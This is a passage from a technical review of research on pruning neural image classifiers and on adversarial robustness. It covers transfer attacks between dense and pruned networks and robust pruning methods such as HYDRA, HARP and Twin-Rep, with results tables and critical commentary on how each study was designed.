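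The results at low sparsity are weaker evidence, because many of the changes may be random differences between sets of networks. At a 5% significance level, the test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, and it flagged 68 at 30% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues also stored the weights with 16 bits instead of 32, which should barely affect a network's answers. They still found 58 affected classes and 2,019 exemplars, more exemplars than at 30% sparsity.

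A dense network also did poorly on the exemplars found at 90% sparsity, classifying 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 81.20% of other images. Hooker and colleagues had 85 volunteers examine 1,230 images without knowing which were exemplars. The volunteers judged that 43.55% of the exemplars required distinguishing very similar classes, compared with 8.9% of the other images. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20.05% of the exemplars and 8.9% of the others. When the label is wrong, the pruned network's new answer may be no worse than the old one. Ambiguous images probably lie near a decision boundary, which would fit the results of Piras and colleagues, but Hooker and colleagues didn't measure distances to the boundary.

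### Corrupted and naturally difficult photographs

Hooker and colleagues also tested the networks on two harder test sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet test images with computer-generated corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because image classifiers tend to get them wrong.

| Test images | Dense | 90% sparsity | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
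| ImageNet, clean | 76.68% | 72.60% | −5.3% |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 69.49% | 64.12% | −7.7% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 45.43% | 32.88% | −27.6% |
| ImageNet-C, impulse noise | 42.23% | 25.29% | −40.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.89% | 0.36% | −59.8% |

Heavy pruning made the networks much more sensitive to noise, but the effect was far smaller at lower sparsity. At 70% sparsity, accuracy under impulse noise was 10.2% lower than the dense network's in relative terms.

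ImageNet-A can't show whether pruned networks are easier to attack, because its photographs are naturally difficult rather than perturbed to fool the network being tested. The large relative loss also reflects small counts, a fall from about 67 correct photographs to about 27 out of 7,500. The paper's appendix presents the result as a sign that pruned networks are more brittle to "adversarial examples", but its main text distinguishes these tests from attacks with a perturbation budget. ImageNet-C has the same limitation, because random noise isn't chosen to exploit a network's weak points.

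Hooker and colleagues fixed the sparsity and measured the damage. In 2021, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, in *Lost in Pruning*, turned this around and asked how far they could prune before doing damage. They define a network's prune potential as the highest sparsity at which its accuracy stays within half a percentage point of the dense network's on the same kind of data. They pruned and retrained networks in rounds, here by weight magnitude on CIFAR-10:

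| Network | Prune potential, clean images | Prune potential, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WideResNet16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |

On clean images, VGG16 and the WideResNet could be pruned equally heavily without losing accuracy. On corrupted images, however, VGG16 had to keep 19.1% of its weights, rather than 2%, to match the unpruned network. The figures for corrupted images are averages, and for a few kinds of noise ResNet20's prune potential was close to zero, meaning that almost any pruning reduced its accuracy.

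Liebenwein and colleagues restored much of the lost potential by adding nine kinds of corruption to the training images, and they tested the networks on other kinds. But the training and test corruptions came from the same broad families, such as noise and blur, and the researchers suspect that the losses would be larger again on adversarial inputs.

### How closely a pruned network follows its parent

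Liebenwein and colleagues also compared each pruned network with its parent and with a second dense network trained separately. They found the most informative 10% of pixels in each of 2,000 images by repeatedly masking the pixel that mattered least to a network's confidence. The parent's informative pixels were enough for its pruned copies to make confident, correct predictions, but not for the separately trained network. They then added random noise to images. The pruned copies' predictions matched the parent's more often than the separate network's did, though the match weakened as sparsity rose.

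A pruned network's decision boundary appears to stay near its parent's, which helps an attacker who builds adversarial examples on the parent to use against the pruned network. Suppose that, in some direction, the parent's boundary is 3/255 from an image and the pruned network's is 4/255 away. PGD can use its full budget of 8/255 and cross both boundaries. DeepFool stops just past the parent's boundary, so its example may not fool the pruned network. An attack that finds smaller changes can therefore transfer less well.

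### From the dense network to the pruned copy, and back

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) describes three attacks involving compressed models. An attacker can buy a product and build adversarial examples on the compressed network inside it. If a company has compressed a publicly available model, the attacker can build them on the public version instead. An attacker can also use a compressed product to attack the hidden dense model behind it. In the paper's example, an intelligence agency buys consumer security cameras to learn how to defeat government products derived from the same full model.

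They tested all three on a LeNet5 digit classifier with 99.36% clean accuracy and on CifarNet, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.93%. They pruned individual weights with a method that lets deleted weights return if they become useful again, and attacked with DeepFool and two iterative versions of the fast gradient method. With light pruning, adversarial examples transferred in both directions. Those from the dense network were slightly less effective against pruned copies near the sparsity at which clean accuracy was about to fall. Examples from extremely sparse networks didn't work on the dense one, but those networks had lost much of their clean accuracy. (The paper's conclusion describes attacks from heavily pruned networks as effective, which contradicts its own results.)

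For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained pairs of dense networks from different random starts and transferred DeepFool examples between them. Only 7% transferred for LeNet5 and 60% for CifarNet, so two networks trained for the same task don't necessarily share adversarial examples.

The attacks may have been stronger than usual, which would make them transfer more easily. One of them took twelve steps of up to 0.02 per pixel value, and by the paper's description this limit applied to each step, not to the total. An attacker could therefore change a value by up to 0.24, nearly eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

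Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, give figures for larger networks. They trained four dense networks on clean CIFAR-10 images, removed up to half of the filters in rounds with fine-tuning, and tested the copies on adversarial examples built on the dense networks. The table shows accuracy with half of the filters removed by ℓ2 norm:

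| Network | Dense, clean | Pruned, clean | Dense, PGD | Pruned, PGD from dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 79.2% | 80.0% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| ResNet50 | 78.1% | 70.4% | 7.8% | 8.3% |
| VGG19 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 7.7% | 7.6% |

Adversarial examples built on the original networks fooled the pruned copies about as often as the originals. Removing 10% of DenseNet121's filters with another ranking method seemed to offer some protection, raising accuracy under PGD from 7.1% to 18.4%. But accuracy fell to 6.8% with 20% removed, so the gain may be a quirk of one training run.

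Vora and colleagues show that their pruned networks kept the weaknesses of the dense networks they came from. They also conclude that pruning doesn't undermine robustness, but their test can't establish this because they never attacked the pruned networks directly. The pruned networks may have had new weaknesses as well.

In September 2026, Rehman and Shafique measured direct and transferred attacks side by side on their brain-signal decoders. They define transfer efficiency as

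(clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred PGD) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct PGD),

with all three accuracies measured on the network under attack. A value of 1 means that a transferred attack does as much damage as a direct one.

| Network compared with the dense one | Dense to compressed | Compressed to dense | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 50% sparsity | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
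| EEGNet, 8-bit weights | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% sparsity | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit weights | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

Pruning slightly weakened the transfer of attacks between the dense and pruned networks, in both directions, for all nine people whose signals were tested. An attacker with full access to the pruned EEGNet could cut its accuracy from 58.4% to 23.6%. By the formula, an attacker with only the dense network could cut it to about 25%. Storing the weights in 8 bits weakened transfer even less than pruning did.

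The last column gives a possible reason. It measures how closely the two networks' gradients align, with 1 meaning identical directions. PGD follows these gradients, so an attack built on one network should work less well on the other as their gradients diverge. However, gradient alignment and attack transfer didn't consistently rise and fall together from person to person, and Rehman and Shafique don't treat the link as causal.

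*Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) found that attacks on an image transformer also transferred less well to its pruned versions as sparsity increased, though they remained highly transferable. Universal perturbations may be an exception to the general pattern of easy transfer. Matachana and colleagues found that these transferred only to a limited extent between pruned and full networks, and suggest that using different compression methods could make black-box attacks less effective. One of their methods pruned the network during training, so the pruned network may have had less in common with the dense one than a fine-tuned copy would.

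### Pruning to block transferred attacks

*Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2022) presents a method intended to make a pruned network resist adversarial examples generated on the original dense network. The method runs PGD on the dense network and computes the gradient of the loss on the resulting images with respect to each weight. It then deletes the weights with the largest positive gradients and fine-tunes the rest for 40 epochs.

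They tested it on ResNet20, VGG, GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2 with CIFAR-10, at compression ratios from 2 to 32 (50% to 96.9% sparsity). They ran PGD for ten steps with a budget of 8/255 and averaged three runs. When they ranked all the weights in one list, the pruned networks resisted transferred examples in all four architectures and at every compression ratio, but had somewhat lower clean accuracy than conventionally pruned networks. Ranking within each layer usually left a network that couldn't learn the task, and worked only for ResNet20 and VGG at a ratio of 2.

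The protection disappeared when O'Brien Weiss and colleagues attacked the pruned networks directly. They say that none of the methods they tested, including their own, gives enough robustness to count as a defence. Greedy adversarial pruning seems to move the adversarial examples without removing them.

It isn't clear that the method works by deleting the weights responsible for mistakes. To a first approximation, deleting a weight θ changes the loss by −θ times its gradient. With a gradient of 3, deleting a weight of 0.2 lowers the loss on adversarial images by 0.6, but deleting one of −0.2 raises it by 0.6. The method treats these two weights alike. It may help mainly by making the pruned network unlike its parent, since it also deletes many large weights that other methods keep. Random pruning supports this explanation because it ignores adversarial images but also gave high accuracy on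 transferred examples at low compression ratios.

The test also favoured the method. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues built the transferred examples from training images, and the method had used adversarial versions of training images to choose which weights to delete. Accuracy on these examples was never far below clean accuracy on test images, but networks usually do better on images they have trained on, so examples built from new images would be a fairer test.

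### A public dense model and a private pruned one

A company that prunes a public model gains little security by keeping the pruned weights secret. An attacker can download the dense version, run PGD on it for as long as needed, and submit only the resulting images to the product. The attacker doesn't have to train a substitute network, which the black-box attack in the early study by Wang, Ding and colleagues required. The attacker could also prune the public model in several common ways and look for image changes that fool every copy.

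Training a new network from different random weights may block more transferred attacks than pruning an existing one, but the protection is hard to predict, as the gap between LeNet5's 7% and CifarNet's 60% shows. Training from scratch also loses the benefit of the public model's training. Neither approach helps once someone extracts the weights from a device and attacks them directly.

Even when a company keeps its dense model private, anyone who can read the weights of a pruned product can use them to build attacks on the dense model, and perhaps on other products made from it. Zhao and colleagues compare this to Heartbleed, a software flaw that forced the owners of many unrelated systems to install patches.

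A security test of a pruned model should therefore include both direct attacks and attacks transferred from the dense model it came from, and count an image as robust only if both fail. Running both also checks for gradient masking. Rehman and Shafique's pruned decoders showed no sign of masking, because direct attacks did more damage than transferred ones.

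## Pruning methods that try to preserve robustness

Robust pruning uses adversarial examples to choose which weights to keep, to train the weights that remain, or both. The simplest version adds adversarial training to magnitude pruning. An engineer trains the dense network on PGD examples, deletes its smallest weights and fine-tunes the rest on more PGD examples. Most newer methods also change how they choose weights, because a small weight that matters little on clean images can be important under attack.

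### Why small weights can matter under attack

Suppose the correct class leads its rival by h₁ + 0.1·h₂ − 0.2, where h₁ and h₂ are two hidden features. On a clean image h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the lead is 0.8 and the weight of 0.1 contributes nothing to it. An attacker can push h₁ down to 0.1, but only with pixel changes that also raise h₂ to 2. The lead is then 0.1, and the network still classifies the image correctly. If pruning removed the small weight, the lead under attack would be −0.1 and the attack would succeed, although the lead on the clean image would still be 0.8.

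The slope of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the feature that the weight multiplies. In this example, the slope is zero on the clean image and far from zero on the attacked one. A pruning rule that estimates importance from the loss will therefore treat this weight as unimportant unless it uses attacked images.

Adversarial training also leaves fewer weights close to zero, so fewer can be removed without much loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports this for VGG-16, and *Robust Sparse Regularization* (Rakin, He and colleagues, 2019) reports it for ResNet-18. When Rakin and colleagues set the smallest 85% of weights in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 to zero, its clean accuracy fell from 86.11% to 70.31% and its accuracy under PGD fell from 44.31% to 31.00%.

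They avoided nearly all of this damage without changing the ranking rule. An ℓ1 penalty during adversarial training pushed many weights towards zero before pruning, and the same pruning then lowered accuracy under PGD only from 46.94% to 46.80%. Their full method also adds trainable random noise to the weights, and its pruned network had 53.03% accuracy under PGD. But the unpruned network with the same training had 52.94%, so the extra robustness did not come from pruning. Some of the gain may be gradient masking, because the noise stays on at test time and the attack took only seven steps.

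### The common objective

Robust pruning combines the adversarial training problem with the mask and the limit on nonzero weights:

min over θ and m of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ], with at most k ones in m.

Nobody can find the most robust mask exactly, because PGD only approximates the worst input change δ and there are far too many masks to try. Practical methods differ mainly in when they choose the mask and what they hold fixed while choosing it. Pavlitska and colleagues found methods that prune before, after, or in alternation with adversarial training. ANP-VS, for example, alternates between updating the weights and updating a mask over whole units.

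### HYDRA

Vikash Sehwag and colleagues, who published *HYDRA* in 2020, split the problem in two. They search for a mask while the weights stay fixed, then train the weights while the mask stays fixed:

1. Train the dense network on PGD examples.
2. Give every weight θ a score, s = √(6/n) · θ / θ_max, where θ_max is the largest absolute weight in its layer and n is the number of inputs to each of the layer's filters.
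3. Freeze the weights. For each batch of images, build a network from the k weights with the largest absolute scores, run PGD against it, and use the loss on the attacked images to update every score.
4. After 20 epochs, freeze the mask that keeps the k largest scores.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights on PGD examples, starting from their values in the dense network.

For a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input channels, n is 576 and the factor √(6/n) is about 0.10. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a weight of 0.25 starts with a score of about 0.05. Within each layer, the initial scores rank the weights by magnitude, so HYDRA starts with the same mask as layerwise magnitude pruning. It also prunes every layer to the same sparsity.

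In step 3, a tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask unchanged, so the score's true gradient is usually zero. HYDRA instead computes gradients as if each mask entry changed one-for-one with its score. The gradient for a score is then the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked weight, multiplied by θ. For example, suppose the mask currently removes a weight of 0.2, and the loss on attacked images has a gradient of −3 with respect to the masked weight. Restoring the weight would lower the loss by about 0.6, and training raises its score in proportion, so the weight can return to the top k. O'Brien Weiss and colleagues' greedy adversarial pruning used the gradient with respect to the masked weight without multiplying it by θ.

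Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with magnitude pruning on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training before and after pruning in both cases. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255:

| Sparsity | VGG16, magnitude | VGG16, HYDRA | WideResNet-28-4, magnitude | WideResNet-28-4, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 51.9% | 51.9% | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| 90% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 53.8% | 55.2% |
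| 95% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 48.8% | 54.2% |
| 99% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 36.1% | 47.3% |

HYDRA's advantage on VGG16 grew from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 at 99%, where its clean accuracy was also ten points higher. The advantage grew with sparsity at a training and attack budget of 2/255 as well. The mask search increased total training time by only about a tenth. On ImageNet, at 4/255, a ResNet50 with 99% sparsity kept 13.0% accuracy under attack with HYDRA and 9.8% with magnitude pruning. The dense network had 32.0%, so neither method preserved most of its robustness.

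The starting scores were essential. When Sehwag and colleagues gave VGG16 random scores instead, the best result at 90% sparsity was 45.2%, below plain magnitude pruning. Learning on attacked images seems to improve the ranking of weights by size more than it replaces it. Consistent with this, HYDRA's final masks still remove the very smallest weights but keep some fairly small ones in place of larger ones.

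Some of HYDRA's advantage comes from learning a mask rather than from using adversarial examples, since learned scores also beat magnitude pruning when all the training was on clean images. To separate the two effects, one could learn a mask on clean images and then fine-tune adversarially, with the same number of epochs as HYDRA.

### Is the measured robustness real?

*HYDRA* reports AutoAttack results for both a pruned network and its dense parent. The dense VGG16 kept 48.3% accuracy and the network with 95% sparsity kept 44.8%. Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.5 points under AutoAttack and 3.2 under PGD, which is good evidence that gradient masking didn't hide much of the loss in this case.

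One apparent gain in robustness, on SVHN, is less certain. A WideResNet at 90% sparsity had 62.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 60.1% for the dense network it was pruned from. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*, later attacked a HYDRA network with the same architecture, sparsity and clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 88.8% under FGSM, 43.9% under 50-step PGD, 38.3% under 100-step PGD and 30.6% under AutoAttack. Such a large drop under stronger attacks suggests that misleading gradients produced the apparent gain.

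### Sparse from the start

Pruning a trained network is much easier than training a sparse one adversarially from scratch. Sehwag and colleagues trained VGG4, a small network with 460,000 weights when dense, at several levels of sparsity. With adversarial training at 75% sparsity, it kept 74% of the dense network's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 79% at ε = 2/255. With ordinary training, it kept 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy at the same sparsity.

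At 99% sparsity, a VGG16 network trained from scratch had 24.6% accuracy under PGD, which was 47% of the dense network's accuracy under that attack. A network pruned with HYDRA to the same number of weights retained 80% of the dense network's accuracy.

A mask can even add robustness that the dense network never had. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG16 with ordinary training and 0% accuracy under PGD, and searched for a mask that removed half its weights. The masked network had 43.5% accuracy under attack, even though the remaining weights were unchanged. Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is evidently a powerful form of training, so comparing a network with a learned mask to its dense parent partly compares different amounts of training.

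HYDRA can also remove whole filters, but this reduces robustness much more than removing individual weights. Removing half of VGG16's filters lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude ranking.

### Pruning during adversarial training

Ye and colleagues choose the mask and train the weights at the same time, using a method called ADMM (alternating direction method of multipliers). Besides the ordinary weights θ, it keeps a sparse copy z and a running total u of the difference between them, and repeats three steps:

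1. Train θ on PGD examples, with an added penalty of (ρ/2)·‖θ − z + u‖² that pulls the weights towards the sparse copy.
2. Build a new z from the largest entries of θ + u in each layer, and set its other entries to zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

A weight that step 2 sets to zero in the sparse copy is pulled towards zero by the penalty. If the loss on attacked images keeps the weight away from zero, the difference accumulates in u. This strengthens the pull but also enlarges θ + u, which can make the weight nonzero in the sparse copy again. Sehwag and colleagues describe the method as a magnitude heuristic, which is only partly fair because the adversarial loss influences which entries become large.

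For filter pruning, step 2 ranks whole filters, so the pruned network has the same shape as an ordinary small network. Ye and colleagues could therefore compare pruning with training a small network from scratch. Width 16 is the largest network in the table. Each pair of figures is clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Data and final width | Trained at this width | Pruned from width 16 |
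|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 96.19% / 87.79% |
| MNIST, 2 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 98.07% / 89.95% |
| MNIST, 4 | 98.15% / 91.38% | 98.87% / 94.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 64.17% / 37.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 81.83% / 48.00% |

Mądry and colleagues couldn't train the smallest kind of MNIST network against PGD, and it gave every image the same label. Pruning produced a network of the same shape with 87.79% accuracy under attack, so the shape had enough capacity for a robust classifier that ordinary adversarial training had failed to find. Ye and colleagues tried training the small network with seven initialization methods, using ten random seeds for each. Almost every run failed, and the rare successes were much less accurate than the pruned networks. Some failures that researchers attribute to lost capacity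 may therefore be due to difficulty in training.

The network being pruned doesn't need to be very large. On CIFAR-10, pruning to width 1 gave between 37.78% and 38.01% accuracy under PGD whether the starting width was 2, 4, 8 or 16. The pruned networks were still less accurate under PGD than the largest dense network, which had 49.31%. Removing individual weights preserved robustness better than removing filters, as in the early MNIST results of Wang, Ding and colleagues.

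### Robust lottery tickets

*The Search for Sparse, Robust Neural Networks* (2019) used adversarial training to look for lottery tickets, which are sparse networks that train well after being reset to their starting weights. It reported finding networks that were both sparse and robust.

Ye and colleagues had reached a more negative conclusion earlier that year. They initialized small digit classifiers with weights from larger ones, and adversarial training failed in six of ten combinations. However, a width-2 network initialized from a width-8 one reached 90.19% accuracy under PGD, after training at width 2 without inherited weights had failed.

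The disagreement seems to be mostly about how to search for robust tickets. Wang, Liao and colleagues attribute their more positive results to removing individual weights over many rounds and ranking those weights across the whole network. Their VGG16 ticket with 90% sparsity was about as robust to PGD attacks as the dense network. They suggest that a robust ticket needs more weights than an ordinary one because its decision boundary is more complicated. *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (2020) also found that tickets exist under adversarial training.

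Finding a ticket this way doesn't save training time, because the search starts by training the dense network. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022) reduces this time by looking for structured tickets early in adversarial training, when they have already begun to emerge. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) searches over masks to find robust subnetworks in networks with random weights, without training those weights, much as with the masked VGG16 in the HYDRA experiments.

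### Rewiring a sparse network

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, start with a sparse network instead of pruning a dense one, and change its connections during adversarial training. Each connection has a fixed sign and a learned magnitude. Training updates the magnitudes using the loss on attacked images, a prior that favours sparsity, and random noise. When a magnitude reaches zero, the method removes that connection and adds a new one elsewhere, so the network stays within its limit on connections throughout training.

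They compared this with sparse networks whose connections stayed fixed, including some with the same number of connections in each layer as the final rewired network. Rewiring did better, so its benefit came partly from which connections it found, not only from how many it placed in each layer. The method suits hardware that can't hold a dense network during training, but it can't produce structured sparsity.

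### Splitting each weight in two

Twin-Rep, a method by Li, Qiu and colleagues, replaces each weight during training with the product of two learned numbers, θ = w₁·w₂. It trains both factors adversarially, deletes the weights with the smallest products partway through, and continues training the rest. It then multiplies each remaining pair of factors, so the finished network stores one number per weight.

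The products become sparse because of weight decay, which penalises the squares of the factors. For a given product θ, the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² is 2|θ|, reached when the factors have equal magnitude. For example, the penalty on a weight of 0.04 is smallest when both factors are 0.2 and their squares add up to 0.08. Decay on the factors therefore acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the weight, which favours exact zeros. Li, Qiu and colleagues instead describe it as equivalent to ordinary weight decay. That is correct for a single decay step but leaves out how the two factors change the loss gradient. When both are 0.01, the gradient for each is only a hundredth of the gradient for the weight, so a weight near zero tends to stay there.

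The Twin-Rep paper argues that strong explicit penalties harm robustness and mild ones leave too few small weights. But the best solution under Twin-Rep's decay is also the best under an ℓ1 penalty of matching strength, so any advantage must come from the path training takes. Comparing Twin-Rep with Rakin and colleagues' ℓ1 penalty at the same sparsity would test this.

In their 2023 results, the gain depended heavily on the architecture. All the networks below used the same kind of adversarial training, with 500,000 extra images, and the figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

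| Network | Sparsity | HYDRA | Bayesian connectivity sampling | Twin-Rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90% | 45.5% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| VGG-16 | 99% | 37.2% | 37.4% | 42.1% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 90% | 51.7% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 99% | 42.8% | 40.2% | 42.9% |

Twin-Rep beat HYDRA by almost five points on VGG-16 at 99% sparsity and by a negligible 0.1 on the WideResNet. The WideResNet's skip connections might make the choice of method matter less.

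### Deciding how much to prune from each layer

HYDRA and the version of ADMM used by Ye and colleagues give every layer the same sparsity. Zhao and Wressnegger (2023), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, argue that this is a mistake and learn each layer's sparsity along with its scores. Their method, HARP, starts from an adversarially trained network and adds a penalty to the loss on attacked images:

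γ · max(N/N_target − 1, 0),

where N is the current number of nonzero weights and N_target is the number allowed. If the target is 100,000 weights and 300,000 remain, the penalty is 2γ. At or below the target it is zero, so nothing encourages further pruning. HARP raises γ in steps, which lets the network concentrate on robustness first and on size later. It also keeps at least a tenth of the target share of weights in every layer, so that no layer vanishes.

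Zhao and Wressnegger ran the competing methods themselves with the same kind of adversarial training. These are their figures for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network and sparsity | Dense | Ye and colleagues | HYDRA | Bayesian connectivity sampling | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 99% | 45.30% | 37.64% | 40.89% | 40.55% | 45.58% |
| VGG16, 99% | 42.12% | 32.21% | 36.15% | 38.61% | 42.48% |
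| ResNet18, 99.9% | 45.30% | 18.80% | 23.97% | 12.03% | 34.32% |
| VGG16, 99.9% | 42.12% | 16.29% | 19.74% | 10.00% | 32.16% |

At 99% sparsity, HARP matched the dense networks' robustness and lost one to three percentage points of clean accuracy. At 99.9%, the other methods had accuracy close to chance (10%). Pruning of the input layer may explain much of this. VGG16's input layer has 1,728 weights, and Bayesian connectivity sampling kept two of them. Uniform pruning at 99.9% would also leave about two, so almost no information about the image could reach the rest of the network.

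HARP's success might seem to confirm that a pruning rule needs to see attacks, but another of Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments points mainly to the division between layers. They took LAMP, a method from ordinary pruning that sets each layer's sparsity from the sizes of its weights, and gave its allocation to the older methods. The figures are accuracy under ten-step PGD at 99% sparsity:

| Method and network | Same sparsity in every layer | LAMP's allocation |
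|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, ResNet18 | 42.31% | 48.28% |
| HYDRA, ResNet18 | 45.84% | 50.07% |
| Ye and colleagues, VGG16 | 37.54% | 46.39% |
| HYDRA, VGG16 | 41.47% | 47.96% |

HARP reached 50.36% on ResNet18 and 48.71% on VGG16, and HYDRA with a better allocation came within a point of both results. Changing the allocation added four to nine points, whereas HYDRA's learned scores added less than two points over Ye and colleagues' method when the allocation was fixed. LAMP never uses adversarial examples, although the weights it measures came from an adversarially trained network. At this sparsity on CIFAR-10, avoiding bottlenecks seems to matter more than scoring individual weights under attack.

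This doesn't hold everywhere. On ImageNet, LAMP's allocation made HYDRA worse. On CIFAR-10 at 99.9% sparsity, ResNet18's accuracy under PGD was 35.92% after learning only the scores and 27.54% after learning only the layers' sparsity, whereas at 99% learning only the layers' sparsity did better. At 90% sparsity, the choice of method makes little difference. MAD, a 2022 method, was about as good as HARP there. It estimates each weight's importance from second derivatives of the adversarial loss, much as Optimal Brain Damage did with the ordinary loss.

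### Methods from 2025 and 2026

HYDRA and HARP keep the weights with the highest scores, so a tiny change can swap two weights on either side of the cutoff. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to make the choice steadier. At each step, their method

1. finds a small change to the scores that raises the loss on attacked images;
2. computes the gradient at these altered scores;
3. uses that gradient to update the original scores.

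S2AP favours pruning masks that would still work if the scores shifted a little. It can be added to any method that learns scores. During fine-tuning, it also trains the surviving weights to tolerate small changes.

With S2AP, a ResNet18 pruned by HARP to 95% sparsity had 49.50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.29% without S2AP. Most gains on CIFAR-10 were about one percentage point or less, and for HYDRA they were often smaller than the variation between runs. Results on SVHN were erratic. For a WideResNet pruned by HYDRA, S2AP lowered accuracy from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95% sparsity and raised it from 31.24% to 42.43% at 99%. Piras, Zhao and colleagues chose the size of the score changes based on the resulting robust accuracy, which would exaggerate the gains if they measured it on the test images.

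S2AP improved some masks a great deal, but fine-tuning then removed most of the difference, as these VGG16 results on CIFAR-10 show:

| Method and sparsity | Before fine-tuning, original | Before fine-tuning, with S2AP | After fine-tuning, original | After fine-tuning, with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, 95% | 31.81% | 38.03% | 40.75% | 41.48% |
| HYDRA, 99% | 20.54% | 29.67% | 33.24% | 34.09% |
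| HARP, 99% | 24.22% | 36.41% | 41.38% | 42.04% |

With S2AP, HARP's mask scored twelve points higher before fine-tuning and less than one point higher afterwards. The remaining gain may come from the altered fine-tuning rather than the mask. A better mask is therefore most useful to someone who lacks the resources for adversarial fine-tuning.

Other recent work extends robust pruning to new kinds of network. Piras, Zhao and colleagues pruned a small vision transformer, and believe they were the first to do so with a robust pruning method. At 50% sparsity, its accuracy under attack was 24.71% with HYDRA and 25.86% with HYDRA plus S2AP. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, studied spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses to save energy. They report robust sparse networks with up to 100 times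 fewer stored weights than dense spiking networks, and estimate that the sparse networks are 8.6 times as energy-efficient.

Simple methods are also still used. Dangarikar and Merkel used PGD training and global magnitude ranking in their 2026 study of how well pruned networks tolerate faults.

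## The trade-off between size, accuracy and robustness under strong attacks

Researchers tested most robust pruning methods on different networks, at different sparsities and against attacks of different strengths, so their published results aren't directly comparable. In a 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues reran many of these methods under the same strong attack and measured how much sparsity reduced clean and robust accuracy. The benefit of sparsity depends on the hardware, because a network with 90% sparsity takes up more than a tenth of its original memory and may run no faster.

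### The benchmark

Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers and classified the 26 robust pruning methods they found by when and how each one prunes. Fifteen, including HYDRA and HARP, prune after training. Six prune before the main training, usually by searching for a lottery ticket and then training it adversarially. Five, including Twin-Rep, prune during training.

The methods also differ in whether they remove individual weights or whole structures, whether every layer gets the same sparsity, and how they rank the weights. Eleven score each weight or filter by its estimated importance for robustness. Others rank by magnitude, some after training that shrinks the less useful weights.

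The benchmark covers ten methods for unstructured pruning, four of which can also prune filters. Piras and colleagues applied them to ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity for individual weights, and 50%, 75% and 90% for filters. They ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results are more reliable because several networks failed to train on SVHN. Even on CIFAR-10, two methods fell about 5 and 15 points short of their published accuracy.

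For methods whose developers relied on PGD, the published robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the benchmark's. Part of this difference may come from retraining the networks, and the sparsities didn't always match exactly.

### What unstructured pruning costs

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for unstructured pruning. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. For plain magnitude pruning and for LAMP, which sets each layer's sparsity from the sizes of its weights, the benchmark gives only robust accuracy. PwoA is a 2022 method that fine-tunes the pruned network to copy the robust dense one, without using adversarial examples. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Flying Bird, which starts with a sparse network instead of pruning a dense one.

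| Method | ResNet18, dense | ResNet18, 90% | ResNet18, 99% | VGG16, dense | VGG16, 90% | VGG16, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | – | – / 39.69 | – / 30.04 | – | – / 35.54 | – / 27.52 |
| Magnitude with LAMP | – | – / 42.19 | – / 36.98 | – | – / 40.12 | – / 33.07 |
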